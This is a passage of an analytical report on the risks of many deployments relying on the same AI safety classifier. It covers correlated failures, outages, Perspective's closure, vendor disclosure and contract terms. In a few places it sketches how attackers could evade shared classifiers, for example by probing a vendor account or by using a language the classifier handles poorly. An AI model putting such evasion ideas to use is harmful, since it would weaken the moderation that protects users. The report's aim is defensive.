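|---|---|---|
| Expected number of deployments affected | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none is affected | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than ten are affected | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | practically zero | 5% |

If 20 such patterns appear in a year, the shared detector has a 64% chance of failing everywhere at least once.

If each affected deployment does the same amount of damage, sharing one detector causes as much harm on average as using separate ones. But a failure across all deployments at once is worse when people depend on having an alternative. Users can move from a forum full of abuse to one whose filter still works, but not if every forum's filter has failed.

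The effect of sharing a detector also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants instructions for malware needs only one chatbot to supply them. A new pattern gets past at least one of 100 independent detectors 99.4% of the time, but past a shared detector only 5% of the time, so a shared detector protects better against that attacker. It protects less well against someone who wants to post the same scam on every forum. If it takes 40 hours to find a wording that a detector misses, defeating 100 different detectors takes 4,000 hours, while defeating a shared one takes 40. The attacker may also be able to open an account with the vendor and test wordings there, where none of the deployers would see the failed attempts.

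Sharing also speeds up repairs. Suppose each affected deployment has a 2% chance per day of noticing the pattern, and a vendor needs three days to fix it. When a shared detector fails, 100 deployments are looking at the same problem, so one of them notices after about 1.2 days on average. The repair then reaches all 100. With separate detectors, each affected deployment takes 50 days on average to notice. Counting one deployment exposed for one day as a deployment-day, the expected exposure per pattern is:

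- about 21 deployment-days with a shared detector (5% × 100 × 4.2)
- 265 with separate detectors (5 × 53)
- about 67 with separate detectors whose vendors warn each other immediately

This advantage disappears if attackers do all their damage on the first day. A bad repair also spreads as quickly as a good one, so if the vendor blocks the new pattern with a rule that is too broad, all 100 deployments get the extra false alarms.

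### The argument against monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. Most of their work concerns hiring, including arguments about the overall quality of everyone's decisions and about people whom every decision-maker rejects.

The first argument comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

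In this example, two firms choose among three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each firm's evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire if errors follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates ranked in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.

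| This firm uses | The other firm uses | Average value of this firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | Its own evaluator | 2.241 |
| The algorithm | Its own evaluator | 2.277 |
| Its own evaluator | The algorithm | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | The algorithm | 2.236 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had, because the firm that hires second repeats the algorithm's mistakes instead of getting a second opinion from a separate evaluator.

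Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. The loss can be small, and in this example it is about 0.25%.

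The second argument concerns what Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call systemic failure: one person receives a bad outcome from every decision-maker. An applicant whom every employer turns away is much worse off than one who gets a few rejections. To measure whether this happens more often than chance would produce, they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected from independent errors:

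homogenisation = P(all *k* systems fail the same person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the individual systems' failure rates. For two classifiers that miss harmful messages, this ratio was 6.4 in the previous section.

"Picking on the Same Person" tests the hypothesis that systems built from shared components fail the same people more often. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased these shared failures, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results with the image model CLIP and the language model RoBERTa. Training only a simple final layer on top of the shared model led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. Two guard models with the same base therefore need not fail on the same inputs, particularly if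 their developers retrained the base extensively.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why common failures are harder to overcome when they come from shared data than when they come from the randomness of training. Suppose a small group of people accounts for one in every 10,000 cases. A random training sample of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on that sample may then fail its members. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 46,000 cases. Training several models on the same sample with different random settings can greatly reduce common failures caused by randomness, but it can't supply information that the sample lacks.

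### Objections to the argument

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model.

Their main objection is that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though monoculture may change which ten. Even when employers share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first employer has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next employer's list. Monoculture also doesn't clearly make a whole social group more likely to be left out. That depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and separate algorithms can also leave out a group that none of them ranks last.

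Hedden and Raghavan also question the assumption that separate decision-makers err independently. Hiring managers share prejudices, and algorithms often share training data, so diversity helps less in practice than the models suggest. A single system can also combine many opinions. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared system that averaged every firm's estimates chose better candidates than firms using their separate estimates, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such a system may be impractical.

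In their view, perhaps the most compelling criticism is that a shared algorithm may explore too little. An algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best can't correct its underestimate of another. Separate algorithms make different early mistakes, so one of them may try the option the others ignore. They prove that, in a model with two options of unknown quality, separate algorithms are more likely than a shared one to identify the better option, given enough time. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying options that look worse.

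### Which premises apply to harm detection

The argument about collective accuracy mostly doesn't apply to shared detectors, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and two forums don't compete to block the same message. If a shared detector is more accurate than each forum's own, both forums are better off using it, at least in terms of average error rates.

The argument about exclusion is stronger for harm detection than for hiring, because no fixed number of messages must get through. Every service can block or allow the same message. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people in cases like this. They give the example of film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor.

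Suppose someone posts the same acceptable message on five services, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the services use independent classifiers, the chance that at least one blocks the message is 9.6%, and the chance that all five do is about three in a billion. If they share one classifier and use the same threshold, the chance that all five block it is 2%, and otherwise none does. The average number of blocks is 0.1 in both cases, but a person blocked by the shared classifier can't post the message on any of the five services.

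False alarms also fall more heavily on some groups. Besides its bias against African-American English and reclaimed slurs, Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, according to Hartmann and colleagues. People who wrote in these ways would have faced more false alarms on every site that used Perspective. Misses can also affect some groups more than others. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97, so Hindi speakers had less protection on all of those sites.

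Different thresholds provide some variety, but if a harmful message scores close to zero, no practical threshold will catch it.

The exploration problem also applies here. When a filter blocks a harmless kind of message, nobody learns that it was harmless. With several detectors in use, some forums would let such messages through and find out. If all forums use the same detector, the vendor has to find out another way, such as by having people review a random sample of blocked messages.

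Discrimination is also easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions, as Hedden and Raghavan mention. Every customer can learn about a shared classifier's biases from a single audit. Combining several models behind one service could also reduce shared blind spots, but customers would still depend on that one service to stay available.

### One classifier under several brands

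A deployer may not know that it shares a detector with others, or that two of its own filters are the same one. In May 2026, UiPath, which sells office automation software, added three guardrails for AI agents (UiPath, 2026). It labels the ones for harmful content and intellectual property "Powered by Azure AI Content Safety" and the one for prompt attacks "Powered by Microsoft Content Safety". Agentgateway, which passes messages between applications and language models, can call the same Azure service (agentgateway, *Azure AI Content Safety*). Microsoft also uses that service for the built-in filter on Azure AI Foundry, where customers can rent models from several developers.

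A company could therefore run a UiPath agent on a model from Foundry, with agentgateway in between, and count three layers of protection even though all three would send text to Azure AI Content Safety. The layers might use different settings or check different parts of the conversation, but they would share most of their blind spots and could fail in the same outage.

These suppliers disclose the connection. If a supplier doesn't, unusual errors that both products share may reveal it.

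Market shares calculated by brand would not show this kind of concentration, because UiPath, agentgateway and Microsoft would count as three suppliers. The number of messages each underlying classifier handles would be a better measure. Takeovers can make sharing look more common than it is. Cisco bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. A purchase reduces the number of independent owners, but customers begin to share a classifier only if the new owner merges the products or uses one firm's model in the other's.

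A single company can also make all its teams depend on one detector. Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running AI agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), Guardrails can check every call that agents make through a central gateway to tools, models and other agents. This closes the gaps left when each team adds its own filter or forgets to, but a pattern Guardrails misses can get through in every team's agents. In December 2026, AWS opened this part of AgentCore to guardrails from other vendors, so customers can now choose a different detector there.

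### Outages and faulty updates

Hosted classifiers sometimes have outages. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of its moderation endpoint that lasted about 36 hours, from 1 to 2 November 2025. More requests than usual failed, but OpenAI doesn't give a percentage. Other incidents were shorter. OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) describes a problem in April 2025 that OpenAI resolved 48 minutes after identifying it. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notice, describes an incident in April 2026 that lasted just over an hour, during which OpenAI added capacity.

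A filter can also stop a product that otherwise works. On 31 March 2026, an Azure customer found that every model had begun to reject requests because of an "invalid content filter policy". A moderator from Microsoft's external staff confirmed on Microsoft's support forum that replacing the filter had solved the problem (Khazraie Zamanpour, 2026, *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*). The thread doesn't establish the cause or how many customers had the same error.

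Failures can travel further down the supply chain. In May 2025, a fault in Azure's OpenAI service caused errors for about an hour in another software company's products, according to insightsoftware's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI outage* (2025). That fault affected language models, but a classifier inside someone else's product creates the same dependence.

Vendors can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. If a vendor with 100 customers gives a new version to five of them first, and the fault becomes obvious within a day, the other 95 never experience it. Google releases Model Armor versions region by region, which offers some of this protection. However, staging makes the 95 customers wait an extra day for any improvements in the update, and a fault that nobody notices during the first stage still reaches everyone.

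### Blocking or passing messages when the detector is down

During an outage, a deployer can block every unchecked message (failing closed) or let every message through (failing open). It may not realise that a vendor has already made this choice. Microsoft's October 2024 documentation, *Content filtering*, stated that if Azure's filter was down or too slow, the request would "still complete without content filtering". The response carried the normal success code, and the only sign of the problem was an error message in the filter results field. An application that didn't check that field would have treated the unfiltered reply as safe.

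During a complete outage of 36 hours, the deployer with a million messages a day receives 1.5 million messages, of which 1,500 are harmful. The table also includes a backup classifier that is much worse than the usual one, with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| During the 36 hours | Harmful messages let through | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Usual classifier, if it were working | 150 | 29,970 |
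| Let everything through | 1,500 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0 | 1,498,500 |
| Weaker backup | 450 | 74,925 |

The usual classifier would have stopped 1,350 of the harmful messages. To stop those by blocking everything, the deployer also has to block 1,468,530 acceptable messages that would normally get through, or about 1,088 for each harmful one. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the number is:

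acceptable messages blocked per harmful message stopped = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *m*)]

These are the additional blocks beyond those in normal operation. A deployer that considers a harmful message 20 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one should let messages through at this prevalence. If 10% of its traffic were harmful, the number of wrongly blocked messages per harmful one stopped would fall to about 10, and the deployer should block everything. Prevalence may rise during an outage, because attackers can read the public status pages where vendors announce problems.

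The right policy during a detector outage depends on what the product does. An AI agent that makes payments can usually wait, since a late payment costs much less than a fraudulent one. A crisis helpline's chatbot should at least give people a phone number instead of an error message. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a trade podcast, recommends that applications stop safely and log the failure when an outside guardrail times out. It also recommends simulating an outage during an active chat before launch. That test would show whether the software follows the deployer's policy or treats a missing answer as "safe".

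The backup in the table stops 70% of the harmful messages and blocks only 5% of the acceptable ones, so even a poor second classifier can be much better than either simple policy. The backup has to keep working when the first classifier fails, so it can't be another brand's product that calls the same service. An open-weight model running on the deployer's own machines avoids that problem. A forum can also hold new posts until the service recovers, if its users can tolerate the delay.

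When many deployments depend on one detector, their outage policies also affect each other. If they all let messages through during an outage, an attacker can send unfiltered messages to any of them. If they all switch to the same backup vendor, the sudden increase in traffic could overload that vendor's service.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective shows what happens when a vendor withdraws a widely used classifier. Jigsaw launched the free service in 2017. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak (a 2021 figure) and that major publishers, including the New York Times and Vox Media, built it into their comment systems. It covered 18 languages and responded within about a tenth of a second. Widely cited benchmarks used it, so more researchers adopted it to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Perspective therefore became a standard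 partly because others already used it, rather than because anyone had shown it was the best.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and a change in its own mission. It offers no direct help with migration and accepted requests for access or higher usage limits only until February 2026. A customer that decided in the summer to rescore its whole archive before the closure therefore had to do so within its existing limit.

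A closure with notice gives customers time to prepare, unlike an outage, but it is permanent. They lose both the filter and the ability to repeat old measurements. A newspaper that has used Perspective to track abuse in its comments since 2018 can't continue the series with another classifier's scores, because the same number will mean something different. To relate the two sets of scores, it can run both classifiers on the same messages before the closure and label a sample on which they disagree. Once Perspective has closed, the newspaper can compare the classifiers only on messages with saved Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will help researchers, but these are unlikely to include a publisher's own comments.

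Some replacements for Perspective recreate the dependence on a shared detector. Vettly's *Migrate from Perspective API* offers a "drop-in replacement" that sends text to OpenAI's free moderation service. Vettly says this covers all of Perspective's categories, but Perspective scored profanity and none of OpenAI's 13 categories covers it. A publisher that switches still relies on a free service from a large company, and Vettly adds another point of failure. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, instead recommended that users of its Perspective plugin move to its tools based on general language models. This gives forums more control over what counts as abuse, but each forum must test its own instructions and model.

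A deployer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer stops offering it. But the open alternative Detoxify covers only seven languages, and someone has to update any such model as slang changes. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and labelling instructions, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. They cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, which Meta transferred to MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

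### Rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators already treat dependence on a few technology suppliers as a risk to the financial system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends too heavily on that supplier. The firm also needs a plan for leaving the supplier.

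European financial supervisors can designate a supplier as critical, inspect it and recommend changes. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain introduced a similar system in January 2025, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical.

DORA has no special rules for safety classifiers, but its definition of technology services covers digital services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, which appears to include a hosted classifier in a bank's chatbot. The stricter duties are more likely to apply if the chatbot carries out payments than if it only answers questions about opening hours. The designation of Amazon, Google and Microsoft doesn't mean that supervisors have tested the companies' filters. DORA's requirements are mainly about security and availability, so a classifier could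 meet them and still miss the same harmful messages at every bank that uses it. Forums, schools and most other deployers are outside DORA's scope, even when they use the same classifier as a bank.

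## What vendors disclose and what buyers can require

A vendor can measure its classifier's errors more easily than any customer can, because it already has labelled test data, results for earlier versions and complaints from many deployers. A buyer sees only what the vendor chooses to publish or must share by law or contract.

### OpenAI's information sheet

In June 2026, OpenAI published an information sheet for its moderation model, 20 months after the model's release. The sheet gives one performance figure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for each of the 13 harm categories. The figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.790 for hate.

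The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the share of harmful messages caught) at every possible threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. To calculate it, a tester can rank the test messages by score, work out the precision at each harmful message and average the results. Suppose a test has ten messages and the three harmful ones rank first, third and sixth:

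AUPRC ≈ (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72

A perfect ranking would give 1. Now suppose the tester adds acceptable messages, so that there are ten wherever there was one before. The classifier is the same, but more acceptable messages now rank above the second and third harmful ones:

AUPRC ≈ (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/33) / 3 ≈ 0.42

The AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of harmful examples in a test set, is 0.81 in both tests. The AUPRC fell only because that share fell from 30% to about 4%.

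A classifier that ranks messages at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of test messages that belong to the category. A score of 0.637 for threats would be weak if half of OpenAI's test messages were threats, since random ranking would give about 0.5, but strong if 1% were. OpenAI doesn't give that share for any category, so a buyer can't judge the figure for threats or conclude from the two figures that the classifier is better at detecting sexual content than threats.

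The AUPRC also doesn't determine the error rates at any threshold. Two classifiers could both score about 0.64 on a test where threats are rare, even if the first ranks 64% of the threats above every acceptable message and the remaining 36% at the very bottom, while the second has a precision of 64% at every threshold. To catch nearly all threats, a deployer would have to flag almost every message with the first classifier, but would get only about one false alarm for every two correct flags with the second.

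As noted earlier, the sheet has no error rates at the default threshold, and its tests date from 2024. It also leaves out other details that a buyer would need:

- OpenAI repeats its claim of better accuracy in 40 languages without a figure for any of them.
- All 13 results are for text, although six of the categories also cover images.
- OpenAI lists several test datasets and names Perspective as a baseline, but prints a single column of results without identifying the dataset behind it or giving Perspective's scores.

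The only figures on bias come from an earlier version of the model. OpenAI trained that version on 69,000 extra examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a demographic group or an object, such as a black blanket. This raised the average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. These figures don't show how the current model treats any particular group.

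A deployer can fill some of these gaps by sending OpenAI's published test dataset to the endpoint and counting how often the default flags are wrong. The result may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because OpenAI trains the model partly on public data.

### Microsoft's note and AWS's service card

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety contains no error rates because, Microsoft explains, no single accuracy estimate would apply to all of the service's uses. That is a good reason not to publish one universal figure, but Microsoft could still publish results for several named datasets. Instead, it tells customers to measure their own false-positive and false-negative rates and suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category. If all 50 were harmful and the classifier missed five, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be 4% to 21%, so a sample of 50 is only enough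 for a trial run.

The note discloses one useful limitation, that the classifier is more accurate on shorter texts. A deployer can check this by testing the same harmful sentence alone and inside a long message. Microsoft defines hate as an attack based on attributes such as race or religion, but the note uses "you are an idiot" as an example of content that the service correctly flags as hate. This could confuse anyone who labels test messages under Microsoft's policy.

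AWS publishes documents called service cards for some of its AI products. One of them, *Transcribe Toxicity Detection*, covers the November 2023 release of a classifier for recorded speech. On one set of harmless recordings, the classifier labelled at least 94% correctly for each of 65 demographic groups of speakers. On artificial statements that mention 13 identity groups, it labelled at least 61% correctly for every group at a threshold of 0.6. AWS estimates that, within five conversational turns, the service has a 90% chance of detecting a toxic speaker and a 23% chance of penalising a harmless one.

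AWS describes the 23% as low, but a buyer can calculate that if 1% of speakers are toxic, the service will flag about 23 harmless speakers for each toxic one it should flag, and only about 4% of the flagged speakers will be toxic. The buyer could also ask AWS how the card's detection figures fit together. If 61% is the share of toxic statements that the classifier catches, and its errors are independent, it should detect at least one of five toxic statements 99% of the time. A 90% chance corresponds to catching only 37% of toxic statements. The 61% may include harmless statements, or AWS may have assumed something else about the five turns.

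| | OpenAI's moderation model | Azure AI Content Safety | Amazon Transcribe Toxicity Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance figures | AUPRC in 13 categories | None | Minimum share labelled correctly |
| Threshold | Not given | Not applicable | 0.6 in one of the two tests |
| Results by group or language | None | None; a list of eight languages | Minimum across groups; US English only |
| Release tested | September 2024 | Not applicable | November 2023 |

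The AWS card is the oldest of the three and covers the narrowest product, but it shows that a vendor can publish error rates at a stated threshold. For Bedrock Guardrails, its main product for screening AI systems, AWS advertises that customers can block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is a best case, and a buyer would also need the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

### Ten requirements for a measurement tool

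Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from the problems that Perspective caused for researchers. They wrote these requirements for a future tool that researchers would own, so some go beyond what a company could get from a commercial vendor.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Use to a commercial buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version, and a record of the model, data and measure behind every result | Essential |
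| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Essential |
| Contextuality | The ability to take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages | High for forums and conversations |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Limited, since most buyers need the chance that a message breaks their own policy |
| Multilinguality | Separate results for each language | Essential for multilingual products |
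| Independence | An open-source tool, separate from vendors and from the systems it evaluates | Only the separation from evaluated systems is realistic |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules open to audit | Labelling rules are a reasonable request; weights rarely are |
| Legitimacy | A definition of harm developed with the communities affected | Mainly for the deployer's own policy |
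| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes | High, through rights to test and to get a response |
| Sustainability | Funding that doesn't depend on one organisation | A notice period and an exit plan can substitute |

Perspective's history shows why validity matters. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A threat at the end of a long post therefore had no effect on the score. Jigsaw also publicly defined toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that were likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labelling rules counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A customer that relied on the public definition would have misunderstood what the score measured.

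Hartmann and colleagues judge that OpenAI's endpoint fails the reproducibility requirement because the model behind its "latest" name can change, and the validity requirement because its categories are fixed. The reproducibility judgment is too harsh, since customers can request the dated version until OpenAI retires it. Open guard models that follow a written policy let the deployer decide what counts as harm, but a small edit to the policy can change the results as much as a new model would. The deployer should therefore number and date each version of its policy.

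A widely used open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI is a simple example of how to keep such records. Contributors give each test a version number, raise it when a change makes old and new results incompatible, and log the date and the reason. A vendor could keep the same kind of record for its classifier without revealing anything about the model's design.

### Reasons for secrecy

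Some information would help people evade a classifier. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) warns that malicious actors could exploit details about performance and vulnerabilities, and that suppliers may regard performance results as commercially sensitive. His analysis is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells a safety classifier.

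The risk depends on how detailed the disclosure is. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who tries ten unrelated requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, and knowing the 10% figure doesn't help the attacker choose them. Knowing that the classifier misses 60% in one language is more useful, because the attacker can then use that language. A list of messages that got through is more useful still. But a deployer whose users speak the language with the high miss rate needs to know that rate more than anything else the vendor could disclose.

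Schnurr suggests sharing information according to its sensitivity. A supplier can publish general facts, give customers confidential details under an agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. He puts performance results in the confidential group, but broad error rates could usually be public, as AWS's card shows. Customers under an agreement could also see which languages the classifier handles poorly and examples of harmful messages it missed. Confidential sharing works less well for a free service with thousands of anonymous customers, since an attacker can become one of them.

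Vendors can also object that publishing a test encourages everyone to tune their classifiers to it. An outside laboratory can avoid this by keeping its test messages private and publishing only the results. But testing a hosted classifier sends the messages to the vendor's servers. The vendor doesn't receive the labels, but it could save the messages, label them itself and train on them. The laboratory therefore needs new messages for each round, or a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping them.

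Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason to withhold weights, code and training data, but disclosing a miss rate reveals none of these. The vendor may still lose sales by disclosing it. Jigsaw's openness made Perspective's failures easier to document, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism Perspective received doesn't show that its closed competitors were better. If only one vendor publishes its weaknesses, it can look worse than competitors that publish nothing. Customers can reduce this disadvantage by asking every bidder for the same figures and treating a missing figure as a bad sign.

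### Independent testing

*Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), by RockCyber, a consultancy that advises buyers, recommends judging evidence by who produced it and what they could see. It ranks evidence from an outside assessor with confidential access above a vendor's own report, however long. It also advises buyers to check the date of the tests rather than the date on the certificate. It concedes that most vendors have no strong independent evidence to offer.

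In 2026, the testing company NSS Labs published guidance for buyers of AI security products, available from the security company F5 as *Evaluating enterprise AI security*. Two NSS Labs employees wrote it, with contributions from two people at F5, two at AWS and one at Microsoft. It advises buyers to ask for detection rates, false-alarm rates and results from real use over a meaningful period. It also recommends negotiating the right to run regular attacks against the product and to compare changes in live use. It argues that vendors show immaturity when they restrict customers' testing.

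This is good advice, and customers of Microsoft and AWS could cite it to them. But all the organisations involved have something to gain. NSS Labs sells the kind of independent testing it tells buyers to rely on, and F5, AWS and Microsoft all sell guardrails. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the three companies supported the work but doesn't specify whether they paid for it. The section on quantitative criteria sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, so vendors could claim that almost any product follows it.

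Next to the guidance, F5 advertises a test in which another laboratory, SecureIQLab, ran 20,000 attacks against F5's guardrails. Before relying on such a result, a buyer should find out who paid for the test, who chose the attacks, how many of the attacks were rewordings of one another, and how many harmless messages the product blocked. The buyer should also ask whether F5 could have kept a bad result private. Suppose a vendor whose classifier misses 10% of harmful messages commissions five separate tests, each with 100 harmful messages, and publishes only the best result. Even if all five laboratories run their tests properly, the published miss rate will average about 6.6%.

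Antivirus testing is a useful precedent. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives run competing products against the same malware, and against clean files to count false alarms. Vendors provide much of the laboratories' income, but publishing comparisons under common rules makes a poor result harder to hide. In 2015 three testing organisations withdrew awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 because it had submitted versions that relied on another company's detection engine, while most of its customers used versions with that engine switched off. Testers of a hosted classifier can best guard against being given a special version by using an ordinary customer account.

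The comparison is limited because experts usually agree on whether a file is malware but not on whether a joke is hateful. A laboratory would therefore have to publish its definition of harm and report results for each kind of harm separately, because a single overall ranking would favour the vendors whose policies were closest to that definition.

Disputes over antivirus tests also show why terms of service matter. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a test, arguing in part that the test breached its terms. A court refused to block publication, but NSS Labs retracted the results in 2019, acknowledging that its testing was incomplete. A ban on testing can hide a product's defects, but vendors still need a way to challenge inaccurate tests.

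Since the 1980s, database companies have used "DeWitt clauses" to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. The clauses are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests had shown Oracle's database performing poorly. In 2003 a New York court ruled against a similar clause used by Network Associates, then the owner of McAfee antivirus software, because its wording misled customers, but the ruling didn't invalidate all such clauses. Before testing a classifier, a deployer should check whether the vendor's contract limits publishing results, sending adversarial prompts or running large numbers of automated queries. A vendor could treat harmful test messages as abuse and suspend the account.

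### What the law requires

No general law entitles every deployer to a classifier's error rates. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not to an ordinary forum or shopping chatbot. Under the Act, the company that develops a high-risk system is its "provider", so a deployer that builds a recruitment chatbot around a bought classifier would normally be a provider.

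Paragraph 4 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. On a plain reading, these suppliers include vendors of safety classifiers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model, so a company that downloads an open guard model may have no supplier that is required to help it.

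Paragraph 4 doesn't list the information that suppliers must share. Schnurr argues that a request for information should relate to a specific legal duty, and that a provider can justify asking for more if the component strongly affects the system's risks. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate throughout their use, so he suggests that suppliers share the component's average performance, how it varies between settings, how they measured it and what might make it worse.

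Paragraph 2 applies, among other cases, when a company turns an existing AI system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. The original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4 has no such exception, although Schnurr proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses there too. A company that plans such a use should check the vendor's terms for an exclusion before building anything.

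If a buyer gets a guardrail from a reseller that sends the text to another firm's classifier, the buyer has no contract with that firm. Schnurr recommends that each supplier collect the necessary information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Article 25 doesn't spell out this duty, so the buyer should put it in its contract with the reseller.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules this year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A company that follows the technical standards the EU has commissioned can presume that it complies, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development.

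The EU's AI Office may also write model contract terms for these agreements, but using them will be voluntary. Model terms don't necessarily settle the hard questions. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that a revision of separate EU clauses for public buyers changed little in the accuracy clause beyond adding a reference to the AI Act.

American banks have detailed but voluntary guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The regulators accept that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor's model, validate it and monitor its results. They also recommend considering whether several models depend on the same data or methods, which is relevant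 to a bank with two safety classifiers. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. It therefore doesn't cover a bank's chatbot but may cover a conventional classifier that screens the chatbot's messages. It is less clear whether it covers guard models that write "safe" or "unsafe", because developers build them from generative language models. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the regulators plan to ask for comments on generative AI and agents separately.

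| Rule or guidance | Status | What it offers the buyer of a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | A written agreement on information and access |
| AI Act, Article 25(2) | Binding from the same dates, unless the vendor has ruled out high-risk use | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
| EU rules on financial firms' technology suppliers (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | Duties to assess dependence on a supplier and plan an exit |
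| Federal Reserve guidance | Voluntary | A standard for validating and monitoring vendor models |
| AI Office model terms | Voluntary, if the office writes them | Ready-made contract language |
| NSS Labs guidance | Voluntary | Questions for vendors |

### Terms to put in a contract

The contract is the only source of enforceable rights for most deployers, and for nearly all before December 2027. A large company can negotiate its contract, but a small forum that uses a free moderation service has to accept the standard terms and can only choose between vendors. Version numbers and published notice periods are more useful to such a forum than promises of quality.

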